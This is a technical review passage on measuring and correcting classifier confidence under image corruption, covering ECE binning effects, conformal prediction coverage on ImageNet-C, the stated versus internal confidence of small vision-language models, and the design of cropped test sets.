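ECE can fall while a model's confidence becomes less reliable as a warning. In an invented example, a model has an accuracy of 0.86 and a mean confidence of 0.77 on clean images, close to ConvNeXt's results, so it is underconfident by 0.09. On corrupted images, its accuracy is 0.74 and its mean confidence is 0.72, so it is underconfident by only 0.02.

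Accuracy has fallen by 12 percentage points and confidence by 5. The gap between them is smaller because confidence started too low and then fell too little. If confidence keeps falling 5 points for every 12 points of accuracy, the two will meet at about 0.71. With further corruption the model would be overconfident, and when accuracy reached 0.50, mean confidence would still be 0.62.

A correction fitted on clean images removes the classifier's initial underconfidence. For simplicity, the table adds 0.09 to the mean confidence in every row for this correction, although actual temperature scaling would change it by different amounts in different rows.

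| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Corrected confidence | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Corrupted | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.81 | +0.07 |
| Strongly corrupted | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 | 0.71 | +0.21 |

On the corrupted images in the middle row, the correction widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.02 to 0.07, much as temperature scaling did with EVA. The corrected figures also make the problem easier to see, because confidence now matches accuracy at the start but then falls too little as accuracy drops.

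A second model could have the same accuracy and the same clean confidence of 0.77, but a confidence of 0.65 on the corrupted images. Its confidence would then fall by 12 points, exactly as much as its accuracy. Yet the gap between its confidence and accuracy on the corrupted images would be 0.09, against 0.02 for the original model, so it would score worse on ECE there. Adding 0.09 to the second model's confidence would correct it on both sets of images, but no fixed addition would correct the original model on both.

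In the extreme case, a model could have a confidence of 0.77 on every image, regardless of image quality. Its ECE would then be zero at any severity that reduced its accuracy to 77%. Minderer and colleagues make the same point about EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which they describe as biased towards a high level of shift rather than better calibrated in general.

To tell these cases apart, a tester can compare how far mean confidence and accuracy each fall from their values on clean images. A developer who knows that a camera mostly produces badly degraded pictures may still prefer the underconfident model without a correction. This is sensible for those pictures, but the model's confidence will be too low on good ones.

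### Signed gaps and bins

The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, needs no bins, and its size is a lower limit for ECE:

$$\bigl|\,\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\bigr| \;\leq\; \mathrm{ECE}$$

ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy when every bin errs in the same direction. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tests a model, Laya, that was underconfident in every bin, with a mean confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767. Its ECE was 0.21423 with 10, 15 or 20 bins of equal width, and also with bins holding equal numbers of predictions. Laya's settings included temperatures between 1.25 and 1.98, all of which lower confidence. A reader who saw only the ECE might have assumed that the model was overconfident and raised the temperatures further.

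The choice of bins has little effect on ECE when a model is strongly overconfident or underconfident throughout. It has the most effect when confidence and accuracy are close on average, as they are near the point where an underconfident model becomes overconfident. Confidence is above accuracy in some bins and below it in others, so ECE depends on where the bin boundaries fall.

Bins distort ECE in two opposite ways. Wide bins can hide errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Narrow bins hold few predictions, so accuracy in each differs from its true value by chance, and ECE counts every such difference as an error. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average chance gap in a bin with $n$ predictions and a true accuracy of $p$ is roughly

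$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

This gives the following values when all bins hold equal numbers of images:

| Test images | Bins | Chance gap at accuracy 0.95 | Chance gap at accuracy 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.021 | 0.049 |

The chance gap is largest at an accuracy of 50%, so corruption that lowers accuracy from 95% to 50% can raise the measured ECE even if the model stays perfectly calibrated. With 40,000 images and 100 bins, the increase would be about 0.011, more than the 0.007 difference between the two ViT models on clean images.

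This effect can reverse a conclusion about which models are better calibrated. When Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for many BiT models after temperature scaling, the more accurate models appeared better calibrated with some numbers of bins and worse calibrated with others. They therefore recommend looking at accuracy and calibration together. The models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed across versions of ECE.

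The studies also used different bins, so their ECE values are not directly comparable. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Hekler and colleagues used 15. Hekler and colleagues repeated their clean-image analysis with 25 and 50 bins and found the same pattern, as expected for models that are underconfident almost everywhere.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) catalogues 82 calibration measures, many of which are meant to fix ECE. Bins with equal numbers of predictions give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width, but some can be very wide where there are few predictions. Their boundaries also move when corruption changes the model's confidences, so the same bin may cover a different confidence range at severity 5 than at severity 1.

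Newer methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a binned estimate of the version of ECE that squares the gaps is biased, and that the bias becomes negligible only when the number of predictions grows faster than the number of bins. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted function that estimates the true probabilities. When ECE uses absolute gaps, this function only needs to identify correctly whether each predicted probability is too high or too low. Each mistake adds an error proportional to the size of the gap for that prediction.

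For ImageNet-C, simpler precautions help a lot. Testers can use the same images and the same number of bins at every severity, repeat the calculation with a few other bin counts, and report the signed gap beside ECE. They can also estimate how much ECE to expect by chance. In a method Lane describes, the tester resamples the model's confidences and randomly draws a right or wrong answer for each, using an assumed relation between confidence and accuracy. If the assumed relation is perfect calibration, any ECE in the simulated answers comes from chance and the choice of bins.

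### When the mix of confidences changes

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, object to ECE for a different reason. ECE averages over the predictions a model happens to make, so it can change when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model is just as wrong as before about each kind of input.

In one experiment, the input is a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the true probability of a positive label is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The model predicts $1/(1+e^{-5x})$. At $x = 0$ both are 0.5, so there is no error. At $x = 0.5$ the true probability is 0.62 and the model predicts 0.92. If the test inputs move from around 0 to around 0.5, ECE rises sharply, although the model and the true probability at each $x$ stay the same.

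Their alternative, the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE), compares two relations:

$$\mathrm{CKCE} = \bigl\|\,\mathcal{C}_{Y|Q} - \mathcal{C}_{Z|Q}\,\bigr\|^2$$

Here $Q$ is the model's full set of probabilities for an input, $Y$ is the true label, and $Z$ is a label drawn at random according to $Q$. The first term describes which labels occur after each prediction, and the second describes which labels should occur if the prediction is right. CKCE estimates both terms without bins, using kernels, which are functions that give similar predictions more influence on one another. In the experiment with shifted inputs, CKCE stayed nearly constant.

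The two measures also rank real classifiers differently. On ImageNet, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic found that a ResNet had a better (lower) ECE than a ViT, 0.316 against 0.389, but the ViT had a better (lower) CKCE, 0.044 against 0.061 (both multiplied by 10). However, their ECE covers the probabilities of all 1,000 categories, not just the confidence in the predicted one. This makes the number of possible bins astronomical, and they say that such an ECE cannot be estimated accurately for ImageNet. The difference in rankings is therefore more a reason to distrust that version of ECE than the usual one.

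They also changed the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet images by up to 50% in either direction. CKCE hardly changed and favoured the ViT at every level. They consider this stability a strength because they expect the relation between predictions and labels to stay about the same when brightness changes.

That expectation is doubtful for stronger corruptions. Under covariate shift, the right label for a given image stays the same, but accuracy at a given confidence can change. For example, a model's predictions with a confidence of 0.9 might be right 92% of the time on clear photographs and 70% of the time on blurred ones. A good measure should reflect that change, and one that stays constant could be failing to detect it. CKCE may be useful for ranking models, but the plain gap between confidence and accuracy on foggy images is more relevant to someone deciding how far to trust a classifier in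 fog.

### Medical images and real changes of camera

Hekler and colleagues also retrained four of their networks on medical images: 780 breast ultrasounds, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 close-up photographs of skin and 109,309 scans of the retina. ResNet and ConvNeXt, the two convolutional networks, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four sets, which differed from the ranking on ImageNet.

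Hekler and colleagues added 15 kinds of corruption to the skin photographs at five severities, including some specific to the clinic, such as black corners and writing on the image. ECE rose with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen on ImageNet-C. Because the same architectures behaved differently after retraining, the fall on ImageNet-C probably came from how the networks were trained and not from their design. Hekler and colleagues suspect the extensive training on large numbers of similar images. Label smoothing and heavy changes to the training images could also explain it, but the study did not test the possible causes separately.

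Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin photographs as on ImageNet but less well on the other three sets. Small differences on those three sets call for caution. Even if all 780 ultrasounds had been test images, 15 equal bins would hold only 52 each, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.03 between confidence and accuracy in a bin with 90% accuracy.

Artificial corruptions may also be a poor guide to the changes that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a different mammography scanner, a different way of staining tissue, or wildlife cameras in new places. Networks that started from large pre-trained models were better calibrated under these changes than networks trained from scratch, regardless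 of the correction method.

For single models, the most effective change was to fit the correction on ordinary images plus about a tenth as many unrelated ones, in this case photographs of textures. With these extra images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data. The textures helped even when the task was reading medical scans, which look nothing like them. But better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary images, as expected if the extra images simply make the model less confident everywhere.

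Label smoothing gave a similar trade-off. Combined with a penalty for very confident predictions during training, it produced the best calibration under shift for most tasks before any correction, but often worsened calibration on ordinary images. This fits Minderer and colleagues' explanation that smoothing lowers confidence on all images, which happens to suit harder ones.

Ensembles again did well, even with only three members. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, while applying it after averaging worked better on ordinary ones. A likely reason is that averaging well-calibrated networks lowers their confidence, which makes the ensemble slightly underconfident on ordinary images but brings its confidence closer to its accuracy on shifted ones. Adding the texture photographs often made ensembles worse, so a correction that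 helps a single network needs to be tested again before it is used in an ensemble.

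## Deciding when to trust a prediction on a degraded image

A system can use confidence to decide which predictions to act on and which to pass to a person. On degraded images, this works only if confidence falls when predictions become less reliable. Confidence does fall in many networks, and there is a plausible explanation, but it does not establish whether confidence falls far enough.

### Why confidence tends to fall

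Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that a network's output drifts towards one fixed prediction as its inputs become less like the training data. That prediction is the best one the network could give without looking at the input:

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of training image $i$, $N$ is the number of training images and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The image does not appear in the formula. For an ordinary classifier, $f^{*}$ gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. That share is 0.1 with ten equally common classes and about 0.001 for ImageNet.

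Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers from the previous layer, called features, by a matrix of weights, then adds constants called biases. Under the proposed mechanism, training shapes the weights to respond strongly to the few combinations of features that are common in training images. The features of an unfamiliar image match those combinations less well, so the product of weights and features is smaller, and it shrinks further in later layers. The biases are the same for every image, so they make up a growing share of the output. When Kang and colleagues calculated their networks' outputs with all the features in a late layer set to zero, the results were close to $f^{*}$.

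A weaker signal from the image can lower a network's confidence. Suppose a ten-class network, whose biases favour no class, gives one class a score of 6 and the others 0. Its confidence is 0.98. If the signal halves, the top score falls to 3 and the confidence to 0.69. At a quarter of the signal the confidence is 0.33, and with no signal it is 0.10.

Kang and colleagues looked for the drift toward the constant prediction in networks trained on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The test data included CIFAR-10-C, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and skin photographs from another country. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its images from the training images. The easier it was to tell them apart, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the constant one.

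Some of the networks predicted a number together with a variance, and their predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs. This fits the drift towards a constant prediction, because the constant prediction for such a network has a high variance. A general shrinking of the outputs would also lower a classifier's confidence, but it doesn't fit this rise in variance.

### Exceptions to the drift

Adversarial images were an exception to the pattern. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool a network, the network's features became larger and its predictions moved away from the constant, possibly because searching for changes that fool the network finds inputs that match its weights unusually well.

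An exception more relevant to ImageNet-C involved impulse noise. When networks estimated age from photographs of faces, their predictions moved towards the constant under blur, but away from it and towards higher ages under impulse noise. The networks may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So a corruption can resemble evidence for a particular answer, in which case confidence need not fall.

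*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) also gives a theoretical counterexample. It proves that, for a standard infinitely wide network, there is always some training set that makes the predictions extremely large far from the data. In a classifier, a very large score for one class would mean a confidence near 1. Adding a single layer normalisation, a step that rescales the features, prevents such large predictions. The result probably matters less for photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data.

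*Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts both findings, each for a different kind of network, and warns that a plausible constant output can be more dangerous than an absurdly large one because people are less likely to question it. This applies more to the age estimates than to classification, since an average age looks like a real answer and a confidence of 0.001 is easy to notice.

### Why falling confidence can still be too high

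The drift shows which way confidence moves, but not how fast it moves relative to accuracy. For example, a ten-class network might have an accuracy and mean confidence of 0.95 on clean images. If noise destroys all the evidence and the output reaches the constant, both fall to 0.10. The network is calibrated at both ends, but the mechanism doesn't force accuracy and confidence to match at noise levels in between. Moderate noise might halve the signal and lower mean confidence to 0.69, while the remaining features point to the wrong class so often that accuracy falls to 0.40.

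Most corrupted photographs fall in this middle range, so the drift is compatible with both ResNet-50's growing overconfidence on ImageNet-C and the behaviour of newer networks that start out underconfident. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how strong it will be.

### A threshold for abstaining

How high confidence must be before a system should answer depends on the cost of a mistake. Kang and colleagues use a reward of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward for answering is

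$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-4) = 5p - 4$$

If the penalty for a mistake is four times the reward for a right answer, and abstaining scores zero, the expected score from answering is above zero only when the probability $p$ that the prediction is correct is greater than 0.8. The system should therefore answer above 0.8 and abstain below it. For a penalty $c$ times the reward, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.5 when $c = 1$ and 0.99 when $c = 99$.

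The rule depends on the true chance that a prediction is right, but a classifier gives only its confidence. The invented numbers below are for a classifier that is well calibrated on clean photographs and overconfident on blurred ones. It is tested on 1,000 photographs of each kind, and the system abstains when confidence is below 0.80.

| Photographs | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Reward |
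|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Above 0.95 | 500 | 490 | 10 | 450 |
| Clean | 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 175 | 25 | 75 |
| Blurred | Above 0.95 | 150 | 132 | 18 | 60 |
| Blurred | 0.80 to 0.95 | 250 | 148 | 102 | −260 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the classifier scores 525 on clean photographs and -200 on blurred ones, so refusing every blurred photograph would be better. The classifier's confidence did fall on blurred photographs, since it answers only 400 of them compared with 700 clean ones, but 30% of those 400 answers are wrong.

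A stricter threshold of 0.95 would give a reward of 60 on the blurred photographs and reduce the reward on the clean ones from 525 to 450. Which threshold is better depends on the share of photographs that are blurred. If half are blurred, 0.95 gives a much higher reward. If only one in ten is, 0.80 gives about 450 per 1,000 photographs and 0.95 about 410.

The stricter threshold helps only because the most confident answers on blurred photographs are still right more often than the others. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, no threshold would make the accepted answers more accurate.

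Kang and colleagues also tried building the rewards into training. Their network predicts the reward for choosing each class and for abstaining, and the system picks the option with the highest predicted reward. With ten classes, the constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the network's outputs drift towards these values, the system abstains more often.

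On four image datasets, this system scored about the same as an ordinary classifier on familiar images, and its advantage grew as the images became less familiar. But the ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it always gave its top label and could not abstain. A fairer baseline would have used the 0.8 threshold with a correction fitted on clean images. The experiment did include a classifier with the right threshold and a temperature fitted on the unfamiliar test images, but only as an upper limit, because fitting that temperature requires the test images' labels.

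### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

A system can return a set of possible labels instead of abstaining, as in *Predicted Class Correction*. This method, called conformal prediction, is designed to include the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%, and works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one.

A common version takes $n$ labelled images that the classifier did not train on and gives each a score of $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true label. A high score means that the classifier gave the true label little probability. For a target of $1-\alpha$, the cutoff $\hat{q}$ is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when the scores are in ascending order. The set for a new image $x$ is then

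$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

With 999 images and a target of 90%, the cutoff $\hat{q}$ is the 900th smallest score. In one clean ImageNet example in *Predicted Class Correction*, the cutoff is 0.9657, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.034.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 900, in which case the set contains the true label. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the images carries no information.

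Clean calibration images and a corrupted test image are not exchangeable. Corruption usually lowers the probability of the true label, which raises that label's score. Far more than 10% of true-label scores then exceed the cutoff, so the prediction sets omit the true label more often than intended.

### What happened on ImageNet-C

*Predicted Class Correction* reports how far the rate falls for all 15 corruptions at severities 3 and 5. The target rate was 90%, and the calibration images were clean. The table shows some of the results. Its last column, calculated from the others, is the share of non-empty sets that contain the right label.

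| Corruption | Severity | Sets with the right label | Empty sets | Labels per set | Right label among non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% | 1.35 | 90% |
| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 10.3% | 1.36 | 83% |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 52.2% | 18.4% | 1.31 | 64% |
| Fog | 5 | 36.0% | 26.4% | 1.16 | 49% |
| Elastic transformation | 5 | 26.4% | 16.4% | 1.42 | 32% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 9.6% | 54.5% | 0.64 | 21% |
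| Contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% | 1.30 | 72% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% | 0.32 | 22% |

None of the 30 combinations reached 90%. Brightness at severity 3 came closest, and contrast at severity 5 was the worst.

A set is empty when no label reaches the required probability. Many sets are empty under strong contrast reduction and noise, so the classifier's confidence must have dropped sharply, as expected from the drift towards a constant. A system can treat an empty set as an abstention. That would be enough for brightness at severity 3, because the nonempty sets contain the right label about 90% of the time.

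Under stronger damage, a non-empty prediction set is not enough reason to trust the prediction. With contrast reduction at severity 5, nearly four in five of the non-empty sets omit the right label. Errors under elastic transformation are harder to detect from the sets alone. The sets are slightly larger than those for mild brightness changes and only 16.4% are empty, yet just 26.4% of all sets contain the right label.

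Methods that allow for a shift between calibration and test images do better than standard ones. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated its methods on 1,000 clean images and tested them on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. Standard conformal prediction failed to maintain coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right label. The methods that allowed for a shift had higher coverage, and one of them kept its sets small enough to be usable under mild and moderate corruption. All the methods got worse as the corruption became more severe.

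### Stated and internal confidence in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer in words, so a user can simply ask how sure it is. The number it writes is its stated confidence. Its internal confidence comes from the probabilities it used to choose the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an answer of $T$ tokens, one measure is their average probability:

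$$c_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_t$ is token $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it and $x$ is the image with the question.

Ferdous (July 2026) compared the two in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, using Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which each have about 2 billion parameters. Each model named the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. It saw every photograph clean and with six kinds of damage at three strengths, giving 1,900 answers per model. The kinds of damage were JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution.

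The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for finding errors, and 1 means every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. The table gives some results for Qwen2-VL-2B. The number of wrong answers follows from the accuracy.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
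|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.93 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its internal confidence usually separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. SmolVLM almost never wrote a usable confidence number, however the request was worded, and the AUROC of its internal confidence ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

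In severe low light, neither stated nor internal confidence fell enough to reflect the loss of accuracy. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell by 77 percentage points, to below the 25% expected from guessing, while its stated confidence fell by 3 points and its internal confidence by 6. Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs made the stated confidence less well calibrated in these conditions, raising its ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

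The evidence for internal confidence is weaker than the high AUROC values make it appear. The model made only one mistake on clean photographs, so the AUROC of 0.92 depends only on where that one wrong answer ranked. The strong-glare result is more informative because it includes 13 mistakes, but the 95% intervals for the two signals still overlap slightly.

In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, a follow-up with the same photographs and kinds of damage, Ferdous (2026) tested whether model size and numerical precision matter. Storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits saves memory but makes the weights less exact.

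| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 0.904 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 0.888 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 0.935 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Lower precision hardly affected accuracy but made the internal signal considerably worse. The larger model had the best internal signal even at low precision, but its stated confidence was still weak.

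For the 16-bit model, expected calibration error (ECE) was lower for stated confidence (0.011) than for internal confidence (0.053), even though internal confidence was the better guide to which predictions to trust. A nearly constant confidence can have a low ECE while doing little to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Ferdous also set a threshold on internal confidence at which each 4-bit model answered 90% of the clean photographs, and kept the same threshold for the degraded ones. Under severe low light, the larger model answered 39% of the photographs and got them all right. Under strong glare, the smaller model answered 65% and got 82% of those right. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −4, that averages only 0.1 per answer, compared with 0.9 on clean photographs. The larger model gave only 39 answers in low light, so its true error rate there could still be as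 high as about 7%.

In severe low light, the same 16-bit model had an accuracy of 0.22 in the first study and 0.60 in the second. This may be because the studies scored answers differently. The second counted "beignets" alone as a right answer, while the first extracted answers that followed the word "Answer:". If the first study marked some right answers as wrong, it exaggerated both the drop in accuracy and the failure of internal confidence.

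Neither study tested a large current model. Companies do not always give users access to token probabilities. For this reason, earlier work cited by Ferdous had to rely on the stated confidence of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. It found that the models stayed overconfident on corrupted images.

### Three remedies and what they require

A developer can correct the confidence for the current conditions, collect labelled images from those conditions, or check image quality separately. These options differ mainly in the data they need.

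| Remedy | Data needed before use | Data needed during use |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration adapted to the shift | Labelled clean images | A batch of unlabelled images from the current conditions |
| Labelled samples from deployment | None beyond the usual training data | Labelled images from the current conditions, renewed when they change |
| Image-quality check | Degraded images with known classifier results | Only the image itself |

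**Recalibration adapted to the shift.** Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, fit two corrections on clean labelled images. The first uses all the images. The second uses a selection with ten wrong predictions for every right one, which stands in for extremely difficult conditions. For a new batch, the method mixes the two sets of corrected scores:

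$$z = \alpha\, z_{\text{easy}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{hard}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{mean confidence on the new batch}}{\text{mean confidence on the clean images}}$$

Suppose the easy correction multiplies all scores by 0.8 and the hard correction multiplies them by 0.2. If mean confidence is 0.80 on clean images and 0.60 on the new batch, $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the combined multiplier is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Multiplying the scores by 0.65 is the same as using a temperature of about 1.5.

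For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.315 without confidence correction, 0.115 with a flexible correction fitted on clean images, and 0.048 when Zou and colleagues adapted that correction to each batch. The gain was much smaller on photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. On these photographs, adapting temperature scaling for a larger ResNet reduced ECE only from 0.426 to 0.381.

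The method uses mean confidence to detect when conditions get harder, so it fails when confidence barely changes. SmolVLM's mean internal confidence was 0.935 on clean photographs and 0.838 in severe low light. $\alpha$ would then be 0.90, so the method would mostly apply the clean correction, although accuracy had dropped from 0.97 to 0.42. The method also applies the same correction to every photograph in a batch, whether clear or foggy.

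Fitting a correction or a conformal cutoff on labelled images from deployment avoids this guesswork. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that standard conformal prediction lost its coverage on shifted images from Camelyon17, a medical dataset, and that recalibrating on 1,000 of the shifted images restored it. According to the paper, the mix of labels must also stay the same, because coverage can differ between classes.

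Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, show how much the labels help. They altered the appearance of CIFAR-10 images, added noise, and aimed for 80% of prediction sets to contain the right label. The table gives the share that did, followed by the average number of labels per set.

| Images used to set the cutoff | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.9 | Noise 1.5 |
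|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, labelled | 75.9%, 0.91 | 51.5%, 0.86 | 30.0%, 0.83 |
| Noisy, with the classifier's own predictions as labels | 70.0%, 0.79 | 49.5%, 0.80 | 29.1%, 0.79 |
| Noisy, with random labels where the classifier is unsure | 90.1%, 1.46 | 90.9%, 3.84 | 78.4%, 4.84 |
| Noisy, with true labels | 80.2%, 1.02 | 79.8%, 2.34 | 80.0%, 5.06 |

Using the classifier's predictions as labels does not help, because the method then treats every prediction as correct. Random labels for the uncertain images raise the cutoff and restore most of the coverage, but Siahkali and colleagues still need labelled clean images to decide which images are uncertain. At noise 0.9, the resulting sets are also much larger than necessary. True labels give the intended coverage at every noise level, but at the strongest noise the sets contain half of the ten classes on average, because recalibration cannot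 recover the information that the noise removed.

Checking whether answers above a threshold are right 80% of the time does not require a huge sample. With 200 labelled answers, the margin of sampling error is about 5.5 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 2.5. Labelling may be harder. If a photograph is too dark for a person to recognise the object, the label has to come from another source, such as a second photograph taken with a flash. Leaving out such photographs would make the classifier look more reliable than it is.

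**A separate image-quality check.** Because both confidence signals failed in severe low light, Ferdous recommends checking the image before it reaches the model. For a simple check, a developer can darken labelled photographs step by step, find the brightness at which the chosen threshold stops being safe, and reject any darker image. This method catches only the kinds of damage the developer thought to measure.

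Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, developed a more general check. They made 2.5 million degraded images and recorded how 75 vision models responded to them. For classification, they based each image's quality score on how many models gave the same answer as for the undamaged version, or on how many gave the right label. They then trained a separate network to predict the score. Existing quality measures, designed for human viewers, predicted the models' performance poorly.

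The trained check had more difficulty when the damage was subtle or mainly in the background. It also had more difficulty predicting whether models would be right than whether they would change their answer. Its score describes vision models in general, so a developer still has to find the right cutoff for a particular classifier.

If labelled samples are available, they are the best basis for a confidence threshold, because they can be used to measure how often the classifier is right in the conditions that matter. A quality check also helps in conditions where no threshold works. Both confidence and a score for blur, noise and brightness can fail to reveal that a sharp photograph shows only part of an object.

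## Building a cropped test set

The effect of cropping is harder to interpret than that of fog or noise because a crop changes several things at once. Classifiers take images of a fixed size, so a tester who cuts out part of a photograph usually has to enlarge the crop. The new image differs from the original in how much of the object and its surroundings it shows, how large the object appears and how sharp it is. Some of these changes make the object harder to recognise and others make it easier.

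### One picture, worked through

In a picture of 400 × 400 pixels, the labelled object might fill a box of 200 × 200 pixels that touches the left edge, halfway up. A classifier with a 224-pixel input receives the whole picture at 56% of its original width and height, so the object is 112 pixels wide.

If a tester cuts out a 200 × 200 crop that fits the box exactly and enlarges it to 224 pixels, the object appears twice as large as before. It also shows more detail, because shrinking the whole picture had removed some.

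The visible fraction is the share of the object's area that lies inside the crop:

$$v = \frac{|O \cap C|}{|O|}$$

Here $O$ is the object's box, $C$ is the crop and the bars stand for area. If the crop moves $d$ pixels to the right, $v = (200 - d)/200$.

| Shift (pixels) | Part of the object in view | Visible fraction | Share of the surroundings in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 × 200 | 1.00 | 0% |
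| 50 | 150 × 200 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 100 | 100 × 200 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 150 | 50 × 200 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 200 | None | 0 | 33% |

All five crops have the same enlargement, so shifting the crop only replaces part of the object with surroundings. A smaller 100 × 100 crop from inside the object has a visible fraction of 0.25, the same as the crop shifted by 150 pixels, but it shows no surroundings and needs twice the enlargement. Testers should therefore record the enlargement and the object's share of the crop as well as the visible fraction.

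The visible fraction measures the share of the object's area left in the crop, but not how much that part helps identify the object. A quarter of a beagle could be its face or its flank. A box also includes some background, so an exact outline gives a more accurate fraction where one is available.

### A control for each change

| Change | Control |
|---|---|
| Less of the object | Cover part of the object with grey and leave the rest of the picture alone |
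| Less of the surroundings | Cover the surroundings with grey and leave the object alone |
| Larger object | Put the crop on a grey background at the scale it has in the whole picture |
| Less sharpness | Take crops of at least 224 × 224 pixels, which need no enlargement |

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) used versions of the last two controls in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, which studies how networks respond to slight shifts of a crop. Their conclusions stayed the same when they took 224-pixel regions of ImageNet photographs without resizing them and when, in a separate test on CIFAR-10, they surrounded small crops with black instead of enlarging them.

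Many photographs are too small for the sharpness control. For these, a tester can blur the whole picture by the same amount as the crop by shrinking it and enlarging it again, as in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* To match a 100 × 100 crop, the tester would shrink the whole picture to 100 × 100 pixels and enlarge it to 224 × 224.

The test set needs a control for the surroundings because removing them can itself affect the result. *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification* (2025) compared CLIP's features for crops with different amounts of context. In tighter crops, images of the same class had more similar features, but those features were further from the class's average for whole pictures. A classifier fitted to whole pictures could therefore do worse on a crop even when it shows the object clearly.

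Grey patches can themselves cause errors, since few photographs contain them. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (Murray, Bowland and colleagues, 2026) lists the hazards of background masking among its findings. Repeating the test with another fill, such as a heavily blurred copy of the picture, would show whether the grey affects the results.

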